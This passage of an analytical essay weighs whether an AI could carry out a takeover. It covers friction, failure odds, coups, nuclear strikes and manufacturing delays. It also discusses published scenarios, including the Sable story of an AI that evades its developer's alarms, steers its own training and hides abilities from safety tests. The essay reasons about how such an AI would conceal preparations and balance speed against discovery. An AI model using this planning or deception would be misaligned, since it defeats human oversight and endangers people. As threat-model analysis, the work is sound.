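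The AI can't use this method on a leader whose decision it needs, such as the only person with the authority to order an army to stand down. That decision may depend on the leader's mood, who is in the room, and what an adviser said an hour earlier. The AI could estimate the odds, perhaps very well, but they might stay close to even however long it thought. A plan that works whatever the leader decides avoids this problem, which gives an AI another reason to want an overwhelming weapon.

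### Plans that can't be corrected

Chaos is most damaging to long plans that have to run without supervision. If a plan has 20 successive steps, and each has an even chance of going as intended, the whole plan works about once in a million attempts. If the AI can watch each step and try it up to ten times, the chance of success rises to 99.9% for each step and about 98% for the whole plan. This improvement doesn't depend on predicting the steps any better, because the AI can retry the ones that fail.

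An AI preparing for a takeover could correct its mistakes this way for months, as long as the failed attempts looked harmless. It could correct much less during the open attack, because it couldn't call back a weapon that had already acted and people would be trying to cut its communications. A weapon that needed no further instructions wouldn't depend on those communications, but nobody could adjust it if conditions differed from what the AI expected.

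The limits on prediction rule out the most intricate takeover stories, in which an AI makes a remark today to produce a chosen result months later, but not a short attack that would end the same way over a wide range of weather and of people's moods and decisions. Whether an AI could find such an attack depends on how powerful its weapon is and how well people have prepared, which are questions outside chaos theory.

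## Friction in carrying out a plan

An attack that avoids chaotic systems can still fail because a delivery comes late, a pump breaks or someone misreads an instruction. Military writers use the term "friction" for the many small accidents, delays and errors that make real operations fall short of the plan. The term comes from Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon. He wrote in *On War* that in war "the simplest thing is difficult", because small difficulties add up in a way that nobody can imagine without having seen war.

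Clausewitz compared war to a journey. A traveller expects to cover the last four or five leagues easily, on a good road with fresh horses. But the next station has no horses, the country turns hilly, night falls, and the traveller is glad to reach a miserable inn. In war, fog stops a report from reaching the general, and rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. An army is especially prone to friction because it consists of individuals, and the least important of them can delay all the others.

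### Whether technology can remove friction

People have long hoped to eliminate friction. In 1804, two years before Napoleon crushed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt, the military writer Dietrich von Bülow claimed that victory depended largely on the angle at which lines drawn from the two ends of an army's base met at the target. If the angle was 90 degrees or more, he thought, success was about as certain as anyone could expect.

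In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (2004), Barry Watts, a retired US Air Force officer, examined a modern version of this hope, that sensors and computers would let commanders see everything on a battlefield. He found eight sources of friction in Clausewitz's book. He was writing about human armies, and some of these sources would hardly affect an AI.

| Source of friction | Would it affect an AI? |
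|---|---|
| Danger, which clouds judgement | Hardly, except through human helpers |
| Physical exertion | Hardly, except through human helpers |
| Uncertain or wrong information | Yes |
| Resistance within one's own forces | Less among copies of itself, but as much as ever among hired people and machines |
| Chance events | Yes |
| Physical and political limits on force | Physical limits would, political ones much less |
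| The enemy's unpredictable reactions | Yes, once people know about the attack |
| Means that don't suit the ends | Yes, for example if a weapon kills workers the AI still needs |

Watts concluded that technology would not remove friction, partly because wars would still involve people, who have limits. Much of that argument may not apply to an AI. But he also argued that important information is scattered over many places and times, and that some of it doesn't exist until somebody makes a decision. For example, an AI can't look up what a guard will do tomorrow night if the guard hasn't decided yet.

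Watts's main historical comparison is between the Gulf War of 1991 and the German conquest of France in 1940. The American-led coalition in the Gulf had satellites and aircraft that could track vehicles across a whole region, yet Watts judged that it suffered about as much friction as the Germans had. More recently, Gardner (2024) argued in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* that new technologies, including autonomous machines, reduce some kinds of friction but amplify others and may add new ones.

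The Germans and the coalition both still won quickly. Watts explains that the difference in friction between the two sides decides a battle, so an AI could make many mistakes and still win if people made more. This helps the AI during a fight, but less at the start of a secret attack, when nobody is opposing it yet and a faulty weapon would fail however confused people were.

### How friction differs from chaos and resistance

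Watts counts chaos and the enemy's reactions as parts of friction. Separating friction, chaos and enemy reactions makes a takeover plan easier to judge, because they call for different remedies. Clausewitz's traveller is held up by a lack of horses, though he has no enemy and nothing about the journey is chaotic. Friction often comes from events with known odds, such as one lorry in twenty breaking down, whereas chaos makes prediction impossible.

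A spare lorry helps if the first one breaks down, but not if an opponent blocks the road, because the opponent will stop the spare too. An opponent also looks for the place where interference will do the most damage, whereas accidents can happen anywhere in a plan. A plan that people discover halfway through is therefore less likely to succeed than one would expect from its record of accidents.

### The arithmetic of a chain

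Suppose a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each has an independent 95% chance. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

For a 99% chance of overall success, each step would have to work 99.95% of the time.

An obvious remedy is to prepare a backup for every step. If a backup is as good as the original and fails independently of it, both fail only 0.05² = 0.25% of the time. The plan then succeeds with probability

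0.9975²⁰ ≈ 95%.

Backups are seldom fully independent, though. Suppose that a fifth of the failures hit the step and its backup alike. Out of the 5% chance of failure, 1% now disables both at once. The other 4% strikes each of them separately, so it disables both only 0.04² = 0.16% of the time. Each step fails 1.16% of the time in total, and the plan succeeds with probability

0.9884²⁰ ≈ 79%.

More backups of the same sort hardly help. Even an unlimited number would leave the 1% that disables everything, and 0.99²⁰ is about 82%.

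| Arrangement of the 20 steps | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| No backups | 36% |
| One independent backup for each step | 95% |
| One backup each, a fifth of failures shared | 79% |
| Unlimited backups, a fifth of failures shared | 82% |

These percentages are invented, and a critic can make any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a chance of success slightly below 100%. Flying a passenger to another continent would look hopeless too, but airlines manage it because they have done it millions of times and because a delay at one step seldom ruins the rest.

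Delay matters much less during preparation than during the attack itself. If one of 20 deliveries is late, a patient AI can wait for it. During the attack, several steps may have to happen within the same hour, and a late step is then as bad as a failed one.

### Why backups fail together

An AI that misunderstands some part of the world will tend to build the same mistake into both a step of its plan and the backup for that step. Suppose it wants to stop an army from receiving orders. It plans to disable the army's satellites and, in case that fails, to break into its computer network. If the army also has an old radio system that the AI doesn't know about, both attacks can work as designed and the orders will still get through.

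Watts describes how American commanders in the Philippines discounted a warning in December 1941. News of the attack on Pearl Harbor reached Manila nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck the Philippines, but the commanders didn't act quickly because they believed Japan couldn't attack them from the air so soon. They reasoned correctly that all six of Japan's large aircraft carriers were busy at Pearl Harbor, but they underestimated the range of Japan's Zero fighter and thought it couldn't reach them from Formosa.

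As Watts points out, a wrong hypothesis can mislead both the people who collect information and the people who interpret it. They look in the wrong places and explain away what they do find. An AI that asked a thousand copies of itself to check its plan would have a similar problem, because the copies would share most of its beliefs. It would do better to ask a differently trained AI or run a small test designed to prove the plan wrong, though either would carry some risk of exposure.

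### The record of coups

Data on coups are the closest thing to a record of how often small groups succeed in seizing power by surprise. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts by soldiers or other members of a state's elite to remove its leader illegally. In 227 of them, or 49.7%, the plotters took power and held it for at least seven days.

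The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, covers 1945 to early 2026 and lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. So about 54% of the coups that plotters actually launched succeeded. If the conspiracies count as failures, the rate falls to 41%. Neither figure is exact. Powell and Thyne leave out mere plots because governments sometimes invent them as an excuse for repression, and nobody can count the plots that stayed secret and went nowhere. (On their data page, Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger in August 2026 and announced that substantial revisions were coming.)

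Many failures had more to do with other people's choices than with faulty equipment. In 1962 Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, failed because he couldn't win support throughout the army. The leaders of the 1991 Soviet coup removed Mikhail Gorbachev from power for only three days.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh has an explanation that fits such cases. According to Australian Outlook's review of his book *Seizing Power*, officers mostly want to avoid ending up on the losing side or starting a civil war. The plotters win if they can persuade the others that they have already won, so bluffing may work better than fighting. High-ranking plotters succeed more often. An AI might be very good at such bluffing because it could forge orders and broadcasts, but officers who knew this would have less reason to believe what they heard.

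Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that the roughly even success rate of past coups is a poor measure of how hard coups are, because it reflects the odds plotters are willing to accept. Plotters choose when to move, and they do so as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. On this account, an AI that could wait for better odds would succeed more often than human plotters do, provided it judged those odds correctly.

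The AI would also have a bigger job than human coup plotters, who usually need to control only one capital before the civil servants go back to work for them. If an AI attempted coups in all nine nuclear-armed states, and each had an independent 50% chance of success, all nine would succeed about one time in 500. With a 90% chance in each, all nine would succeed 39% of the time. Success in one country might make the others easier to take, or it might put them on guard.

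### Surprise attacks

Surprise is easier to achieve than one might expect. Watts cites Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, which found that the United States had never had such complete intelligence on an enemy. American codebreakers were reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages. The attack still took the country completely by surprise, because the important signals lay among many irrelevant ones, earlier alerts had been false alarms, and many Americans expected Japan to attack Siberia instead.

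Governments have misread armies massing at a frontier, so they could also misread a few unusual orders for laboratory supplies. Germany surprised the Soviet Union in June 1941, and Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973. The day before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Kuwait's emir had American photographs of Iraqi forces gathering on his border but was still convinced that Saddam Hussein was bluffing.

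Surprise attackers have found it harder to win the war than to succeed in the first attack. At Pearl Harbor, Japan sank or damaged much of the American battle fleet, but the aircraft carriers were at sea, and the attackers left the fuel tanks and repair yards largely intact. The Soviet Union in 1941 and Israel in 1973 both came close to catastrophic defeat, but they recovered, with heavy losses, because they had reserves that the attackers hadn't reached.

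In the takeover stories, the AI avoids this problem by striking everyone at once. That requires far more complete success than any of these attackers achieved. A weapon that killed 99% of humanity would leave more than 80 million people alive. They might be too scattered and shocked to do anything, but some would be soldiers, engineers or submarine crews.

A secret operation can also fail before it meets an enemy. In April 1980 American forces tried to rescue the hostages in Tehran. They sent eight helicopters to a meeting point in the desert and needed at least six to go on. One crew abandoned their helicopter after a warning about a rotor blade, another turned back in a cloud of dust, and a third arrived with a broken hydraulic system. With only five usable helicopters, the commanders called off the mission. As the force was leaving, a helicopter hit a transport plane and eight men died.

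The mission needed six helicopters, and sending eight had looked like a sensible margin. If each had an independent 90% chance of arriving in working order, at least six would arrive about 96% of the time. But secrecy made the plan harder to carry out. An official review found that the planners had kept the pilots apart from the weather forecasters, so the crews did not expect the dust, and that the whole force had never rehearsed together.

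An AI that deceived its helpers would have a similar problem. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the helper who mixes the proteins can't betray the plan because they don't know about it, but for the same reason they can't tell if the mixture looks wrong.

### A strike nobody can rehearse

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, have studied whether AI could make it possible to disarm a nuclear power in one blow. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers and publishes a podcast, they listed what the attacker would have to do at almost the same moment:

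- Find and destroy every missile submarine at sea, each of which may carry as many as 200 warheads.
- Find and destroy every mobile launcher, though the defender can hide them under netting, build decoys or simply drive them faster.
- Destroy the silos, whose locations are known but which need an almost direct hit.
- Cut off the defender's leaders from any weapons that survive. The American command network alone has more than 150 systems, and some countries' bunkers are about 700 metres underground.

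AI could help with much of this, particularly with finding launchers in large numbers of satellite pictures. Winter-Levy objects that the attacker can't test the whole operation. Nobody can practise sinking another country's entire submarine fleet. Testing malware on the real command network might look like the start of an attack, so the attacker would have to test it on a model of the network instead. That model would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of some of the most closely guarded systems in the world.

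Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president would have to believe that the AI had identified every decoy, and then risk the country on that belief. Even a successful attack on the command network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

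They therefore think near-certainty would be unattainable even with advanced AI. They accept that very fast progress in AI could open dangerous periods in which defenders hadn't yet adapted, but they expect the technical problems and the lack of testing to remain even then. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, writes in her summary that a 95% effective strike, which would leave 15 of 300 weapons, would not change the stakes.

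*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) is less reassuring. Pimpale thinks money, rather than physics, has kept such a strike out of reach, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, an attacker can add missiles for much less than the defender must spend to stop them. If AI brought the interceptor down to $100,000, the country with the better AI could afford tens of thousands of them in orbit, along with radar satellites to look for submarines' wakes.

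This is a serious reply, because with good interceptors the first strike wouldn't have to be perfect, but the interceptors would have to be very good. If 15 weapons survived the strike and each interception had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of stopping all 15 would be only 21%. If the strike were 99% effective and left three weapons, the chance of stopping them all would be 73%. The attacker could test the interceptors on its own missiles, but not on an enemy's newest decoys. Rivals would also see the satellites going up and have time to respond.

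All of this applies to a country using AI. An AI acting for itself wouldn't worry about voters or the laws of war, and it might not mind losing cities as long as it kept enough computers and electricity, so it might accept worse odds than a president would. But it would have the same problem testing its plan.

### Factories and lead times

Most takeover plans require making something. *Contra EY* quotes a pseudonymous commenter who disputes the common idea that an AI could just hack a factory and have it produce anything. Highly automated factories make particular products, and people have to adjust or replace the machines to make a different one. People also bring in the raw materials, move half-finished goods between production lines, and test or assemble the results. 3D printers are more flexible, but they work only with some shapes and materials, and they usually make parts that somebody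 must put together.

An AI could avoid the hacking problem by buying the factory or paying its owners, but it would still have to wait for the new tools. Even when the tools exist, complicated parts take a long time to make. A computer chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to make from raw material. Factories make the same chips all the time and there are usually some in stock, so customers seldom notice the wait unless demand suddenly jumps or they want a chip that nobody has made before.

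These waits add up if the design needs correcting. Three versions of a chip, each made after testing the previous one, would take 42 to 72 weeks in manufacturing alone. The commenter expects that a superintelligence could shorten the process by designing faster machines, but someone would first have to build them. An AI could save far more time by choosing a weapon made from parts already on sale. Lead times therefore threaten a plan most when it depends on the kind of unprecedented invention that the older stories describe.

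The attack might also break the supply chains that keep an AI running. Some people expect the power grid to fail within days if nobody maintains it, and the AI's computers to stop soon afterwards. Others reply that one capable AI with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots could scavenge chips and parts from empty buildings, build more robots and slowly recover. Solar panels can last 30 years, so it would have time. Such a recovery seems possible, but the most equipment would be breaking down at the start, when the AI had the fewest robots to repair it.

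### Fodor's criticism

James Fodor argues that takeover stories skip nearly all of this friction. In his view, three well-known essays, by Yudkowsky and two other writers on AI risk, Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, treat intelligence as the only thing a new weapon requires. A developer also needs precise manufacturing equipment, particular raw materials, experimental data and the practical know-how that people gain only by doing the work. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten to build and fit out. Fodor doubts that a group of people hired online could build a molecular factory in a few months, however intelligent the AI that hired them.

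He raises the same question about managing people. Besides intelligence, Napoleon and Genghis Khan relied on loyalty won through their presence and victories, which an AI would find hard to match by text or video. If it relied on bribes instead, a government could freeze its accounts. If it used a human front man, it would depend on that person's loyalty.

Some of these examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The F-35's schedule reflects budgets, politics and the demands of several armed services, and Lockheed needed only 143 days for the P-80. Many rulers have also governed through somebody else. Fodor himself doesn't think any of the obstacles is necessarily insurmountable. But he is right that people who tell these stories should explain how an AI would overcome them, because a plan looks more reliable than it is when the difficult steps are left out.

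One reader answered him with a comparison to speedrunners, people who try to finish video games as fast as possible. Even without exploiting faults in a game, they finish it much sooner than ordinary good players. The reader guessed that an AI might need anything from a day to five years to get from roughly human ability to swarms of tiny machines. But speedrunners become fast by playing the same game repeatedly, and an AI with a single attempt can't practice that way.

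### Coordination, contingency plans and adaptation

One better reply from defenders of the stories is that an AI could avoid most of the friction inside a human organisation. Orders pass slowly through an army, and people misunderstand them, get tired or pursue their own interests. Copies of one AI would have the same goals and knowledge, and could exchange complete plans in seconds. This advantage is probably larger than any that human commanders have had over one another. It would shrink whenever the copies had to limit their communication to avoid detection, or when people cut the connections between them. It also applies only to the parts of the plan that the copies carry out themselves, so a flat tyre could still delay a driver they had hired.

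Another reply is that the AI could prepare for far more things going wrong than any human staff. If each of 20 steps can turn out in three ways, there are about 3.5 billion ways the plan could unfold. No human planner could consider them all, but an AI might sort them into a few hundred kinds and prepare a response to each. This helps with problems the AI can imagine, which wouldn't include the unknown radio system.

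The third and most important reply is that the AI can notice and correct mistakes while the operation is running, so it doesn't have to get everything right beforehand. In the 20-step plan with a 79% chance of success, a fifth of the failures also disabled the backup. If the AI could find and repair half of those shared faults in time, the plan's chance of success would rise to about 88%. Adaptation can fix faults that even a hundred identical backups couldn't, because it lets the AI discover that its picture of the world was wrong.

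Gerhard von Scharnhorst, who taught Clausewitz, thought theory was more useful when it helped people deal with surprises than when it promised to eliminate them. Clausewitz added that nobody could learn to handle friction from books. An AI would have no experience of taking over the world, though it might have plenty of experience running factories and deliveries.

But this reply changes the claim. In the original story, the AI plans so well that a weapon striking on a timer is enough to win. An AI that counts on correcting its mistakes must also adapt quickly. It must find out within minutes or hours what has gone wrong in places it may not be able to see. It must also build sensors, spare weapons and working communications, and hide them where it will need them, before it knows what the problem will be.

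The American commanders in the Philippines had nine hours' warning and wasted most of it. People who had never imagined an attack by an AI might waste much more time, and an AI that decided in seconds could use every minute. But thinking would seldom be what delayed it. A replacement weapon on a lorry 500 kilometres away would take about six hours to arrive, during which the survivors of the first attack would share what they had learned.

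## Whether the danger depends on a one-shot invention

A plan that relies on one unprecedented weapon is the most vulnerable to untested parts, chaos and friction. Many people who expect an AI takeover reply that their case never relied on such a weapon. They see the molecular factory as an illustration, and think an AI far more capable than people would win without it. Critics answer that without quick nanotechnology, an AI would need human labour, power stations and factories for a long time. They think a takeover with no warning would therefore fail, even if slower ones could succeed.

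Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger would remain without a one-shot invention. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book". They deliberately left general-purpose atomic manufacturing out of the book's takeover story, though they still expect a superintelligence to invent something at least as powerful. Proof that nobody could build a molecular factory quickly would therefore rule out a route they think likely, but it wouldn't refute their conclusion.

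### The Sable story

The book's AI, Sable, belongs to a fictional company called Galvanic, which trains it by a method nobody has used before. Sable thinks better the more chips it runs on, and Galvanic has it work on hard mathematics problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips. A person would need about fourteen thousand years to think as many words, according to a passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version. The story then goes roughly like this:

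1. Training has given Sable a tendency to pursue knowledge and skill, and it does so for reasons of its own as well as to solve the problems.
2. Its thoughts drift into a form that Galvanic's alarms don't recognise, although the alarms worked on earlier models.
3. Sable knows that Galvanic will strengthen whatever thoughts lead to right answers, so it repeats the thoughts it wants to keep while it solves a few problems. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but that would attract attention.
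4. It steals a copy of itself, runs the copy where nobody is watching, and gains access to biological laboratories.
5. It releases a virus that spreads easily and seems mild, but later causes cancer.
6. The plague lasts for years. People turn to AI for treatments and to robots for missing workers, which gives Sable more computers and machines.
7. Sable makes itself far more intelligent, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants.

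Sable's most novel inventions come last. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, lists the speculative technologies in the final chapter, including artificial ribosomes and tiny molecular machines. By then Sable has laboratories and robots, and nobody is strong enough to interfere, so it can tolerate failures. Before that point it needs only a new virus, which is a much smaller step beyond existing biology than a molecular factory.

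Some earlier steps still have to work without a full trial. Sable's way of steering its own training must succeed without alerting Galvanic. No laboratory test can show how a virus will spread through billions of people, or whether people will respond by giving AI more power. But the virus doesn't have to kill everyone, and a plague half as bad might still increase the demand for AI. The book's pandemic also comes in several waves, which might let Sable respond to what went wrong in the previous one.

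The Sable story depends more on human mistakes than on perfect engineering. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that people could have stopped Sable at each obstacle it gets past. Researchers could have taken its strange new way of thinking as a warning, and Galvanic and the laboratories could have had better security. Kraus also finds it implausible that Galvanic does no real safety testing, that the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and that nobody suspects an AI during a years-long plague.

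Europe already has an AI law, so Kraus seems right that a real Sable would face some regulation. But regulation and safety tests might not stop it, since an AI that hid its abilities could pass many of the tests.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't defend the details of the Sable story. They say in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped almost straight to superintelligence. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they suggest other openings, including one with no breakthrough. AIs gradually take over more of the economy while people patch each problem as it appears, until one ordinary day the AIs could remove humans from control if they acted together.

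They also don't think the argument requires one AI to be far ahead of the rest, though they expect that to happen. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they compare two nuclear chain reactions. If each neutron produces 1.02 new ones on average, the number grows about 20,000-fold over 500 generations. If each produces 0.98, the reaction dies out. Two AIs that seem almost equally capable might likewise have vastly different effects. The comparison shows that small differences can matter enormously, but it doesn't show that AI has such a threshold.

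### Why the version without warning needs nanotechnology

Ajeya Cotra's idea of self-sufficient AI helps make the critics' claim precise. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she defines it as AI with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing its own population without any human labour. If a plague killed every human, such a system would keep its power plants running and repair whatever broke.

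An AI that kills people before it is self-sufficient will probably destroy itself too. If it waits for companies to build the robots it needs, people will see them. A machine that copies itself from air and sunlight would let the AI go from complete dependence on people to self-sufficiency before anyone noticed. One reader of titotal's investigation of diamond machines argued that nanotechnology is essential to the story in which everyone dies without any sign of preparation, but that people could still be vulnerable in other ways.

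Another participant replied that Yudkowsky often says nanotechnology isn't essential. He does, but he is defending the conclusion that everyone dies, not the claim that nobody would see it coming.

The reader who had compared titotal's findings to news that a ship's boilers were sound also argued that one failed example should matter. People choose the clearest examples they can find, and if ten of those all failed, everyone should become less worried, so each failure should reduce the worry somewhat.

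Yudkowsky calls his scenario a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. If the scenario would fail, it no longer supports that bound, and defenders would have to offer another plan that works or trust that a superintelligence could find one.

### The exchange under Byrnes's essay

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work more like a brain, argues that AI could take over very quickly, and his argument doesn't rely on molecular factories. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI rather than from today's language models. He points to the human brain as proof that a fairly simple learning method can invent farming, science and rockets. He thinks that once researchers have a version that does anything impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of work might make it superintelligent. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years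 in the scenario *AI 2027*.

Byrnes expects the whole change to take at most two years. A human-level AI of this kind might run on one gaming chip, so tens of thousands of groups could train one, and it might escape before its makers had put it to any practical use. The rest of the world would be much as it is now, with many unused opportunities, which he calls "free energy", such as badly protected computers and people who haven't been warned about manipulation. In his scenario, the AI itself is the great invention, and it can use fairly ordinary methods because nobody is prepared.

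A commenter gave about a 3% chance that a small team with at most a few dozen advanced chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, ahead of everyone else. New technologies usually work badly before they work well, and a larger company could get results from an early, inefficient version by running it on far more chips, so people would see the new kind of AI coming. The commenter thought heavy investment in AI before superintelligence was modest evidence for this view of slower progress, which had predicted that investment.

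Another commenter accepted Byrnes's kind of AI for the sake of argument and asked how it would supply itself. The commenter thought many predictions of doom rest on the unstated assumption that a superintelligence can make logistics trivial, and expected any technology that could do this to need at least a year of real-world experiments.

Byrnes replied that an AI could earn or steal a lot of money within days or weeks, break into computers everywhere, and hire, trick or threaten people into releasing new pandemics. If the power grid then failed, an AI with a solar panel and a couple of robots could rebuild slowly from scavenged parts. It wouldn't need today's chip industry, which people designed for low cost rather than simplicity. It could instead use machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons, and build huge numbers of them to make up for their low speed.

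The critic had guessed that AIs would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. After realising that Byrnes's AI wouldn't depend on the grid, the critic agreed that it could rebuild, though slowly and with difficulty, and that it would threaten human existence.

That concession depends on Byrnes's simplifying assumption that every human drops dead at once. A real pandemic would probably leave survivors, and a few thousand of them could smash the AI's few robots and solar panels. The AI would therefore need either a nearly perfect weapon, which nobody could test in full, or a large robot workforce before it struck.

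A third participant thought the AI would ask people for the workforce it needed, and get it. Without nanotechnology it would need robot mines and factories, which would require human approval, but people would approve if it offered them wealth, leisure and better medicine. The critic agreed that this was a serious danger but said the delay still mattered. If takeover takes one to ten years instead of one to four weeks, people can use AI to help with safety research, and restrictions on AIs inside the companies are more likely to work.

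### Stories that need less invention

Karnofsky avoids superintelligence as well as new weapons. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he argues that AIs no cleverer than people could win by numbers. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. For example, suppose that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and each copy uses 10¹⁴ a second. A copy then uses about 3 × 10²¹ in a year, and

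10³⁰ / (3 × 10²¹) ≈ 300 million copies.

The copies could make money, hack computers and recruit human allies until they controlled a place where people couldn't shut them down. They could try each of these many times. However, hundreds of millions of copies would need computers to run on, and Karnofsky gets his figure by assuming that they could all use the computers that trained the first AI. If the company that owned those computers became suspicious, it could switch most of them off.

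In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the AI gets its workforce openly. In the worse of its two endings, the American and Chinese governments let superintelligent AIs build robot factories in special economic zones, partly because each country fears falling behind the other. Production reaches about a million robots a month. In 2030, more than two years after superintelligence arrives, the AI no longer needs people. It kills nearly all of them with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

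The last step is still a surprise attack with a weapon that the AI can't test on the whole world, but a partial failure would matter much less than in Yudkowsky's scenario because the AI would already have factories, electricity and robots, so it could attack again. Most of the uncertainty is about whether governments would first let AIs run so much of the economy, and whether the robots would work well enough that soon.

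In RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) asked how an AI could kill every human by nuclear war, disease or deliberately overheating the planet. They judged that some people would probably survive even if all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads were used. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive. Gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable, but someone would have to produce them on an industrial scale.

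The RAND researchers could not rule out extinction by disease or global heating. They concluded that an AI would need the goal of killing everyone, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without humans. They also thought that such an attack would be very hard and slow enough for people to respond. This is somewhat reassuring about extinction but less so about takeover, because an AI could take control while many people were still alive.

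### What an AI gives up by inventing less

The table compares these stories. The entries are rough, and some of the times are guesses from the plots.

| Story | Degree of invention | Need for testing | Adaptation under way | Time taken | Visibility to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario | Very high: machines made of new parts | Very high, but no full trial possible | Little after the strike | Days to months | Almost none before the strike |
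| Sable | A new virus, with molecular machines only later | Moderate; human reactions stay untested | Good | Years | An obvious plague with a hidden cause |
| Byrnes | A new kind of AI, then new viruses | High if the AI has few robots | Good before the attack, poor just after it | Up to two years for the AI to emerge, then perhaps weeks or months | Low |
| Karnofsky | Low | Low; most steps are repeatable | Very good | Probably months or years | Moderate: hacking, money and recruits |
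| *AI 2027* | Moderate: better robots and a biological weapon | Mostly in open use | Very good | More than two years after superintelligence | Very high, but people welcome the robots |
| RAND's cases | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Good over long periods | Probably years or more | High for disease and industrial gases |

Less invention usually means more time, and more time gives people more chances to notice. Suppose that people have a 5% chance each month of discovering and stopping the AI. A plan that takes 30 months and uses only reliable methods succeeds with probability

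0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%.

With a 5% monthly chance of discovery, a one-month plan that depends on an invention with a 25% chance of working succeeds about 24% of the time (0.95 × 0.25), nearly the same as the slow plan. If the monthly chance of discovery falls to 1%, the slow plan succeeds about 74% of the time and the fast one about 25%. So a poorly monitored AI has little reason to gamble on an untested weapon. Better monitoring could make that gamble more attractive, which would be good for people if such weapons usually fail.

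Time helps people only if they recognise that what they are seeing is a threat. Millions of robots leaving factories would be easy to see, but voters and investors might welcome them. The AI's preparations would look like ordinary business until it used them for something else. Anyone who expects the slowness of these scenarios to protect people has to explain what would make people object, and whether they would object before they depended on the robots.

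### Whether anything could count against the danger

An argument that doesn't depend on any particular plan working can look impossible to refute. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of using methods closer to theology than to science. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and acknowledge that critics say their work will destroy the world.

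Their charge is mainly about what AIs want, not how an AI would win. They say Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behavior by AIs as evidence of alien motives, and explain good behavior by saying the AIs were trained to seem friendly. By that reasoning, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The objection could also apply to methods of takeover. If critics show that molecular factories would take years, a defender can answer that the AI would use something else, and can give the same answer about any other method the critics rule out.

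Barnett and colleagues also dispute the sharp line between AIs too weak to take over and AIs too strong to stop. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can find and fix problems. Yudkowsky and Soares answer by comparing AIs to enslaved dragons, which will roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grow. As Barnett and colleagues reply, nobody knows that about dragons. But the Microsoft example doesn't settle the matter either, because Microsoft is made up of people who want to keep living in the same world as everyone else.

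Kraus makes the milder charge that Yudkowsky and Soares have not proven their book's thesis. They describe ways a superintelligence could speed up research, but Kraus doubts that even a moderately superhuman AI could easily invent self-copying factories. He adds that billions of other capable AIs might obstruct it. He still thinks the risk warrants concern, since even a small chance of extinction may be too high.

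Yudkowsky usually answers that people can predict the result of a contest without predicting the moves. Someone who plays Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can be almost sure of losing without knowing how. Yudkowsky and Soares think the future of AI is similarly easier to predict than the path to it, because almost every path has the same end.

This is a legitimate kind of prediction, and in chess anyone can test it. Players have ratings based on past games, and a player rated *D* points below an opponent should score on average

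1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half. An ordinary club player might be 2,100 points below a top program, which gives about one point in 180,000 games. If club players started to win regularly, everyone would know that the prediction was wrong. Nobody has a similar record of contests between humanity and superintelligences, so the chess comparison explains how confidence without details is possible but doesn't supply the confidence.

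One of titotal's readers raised a problem with the comparison. Suppose someone predicts that a player will win from a certain position with a particular series of ten moves, then tries those moves and loses. The player might still be able to win with different moves, but the position now looks less promising.

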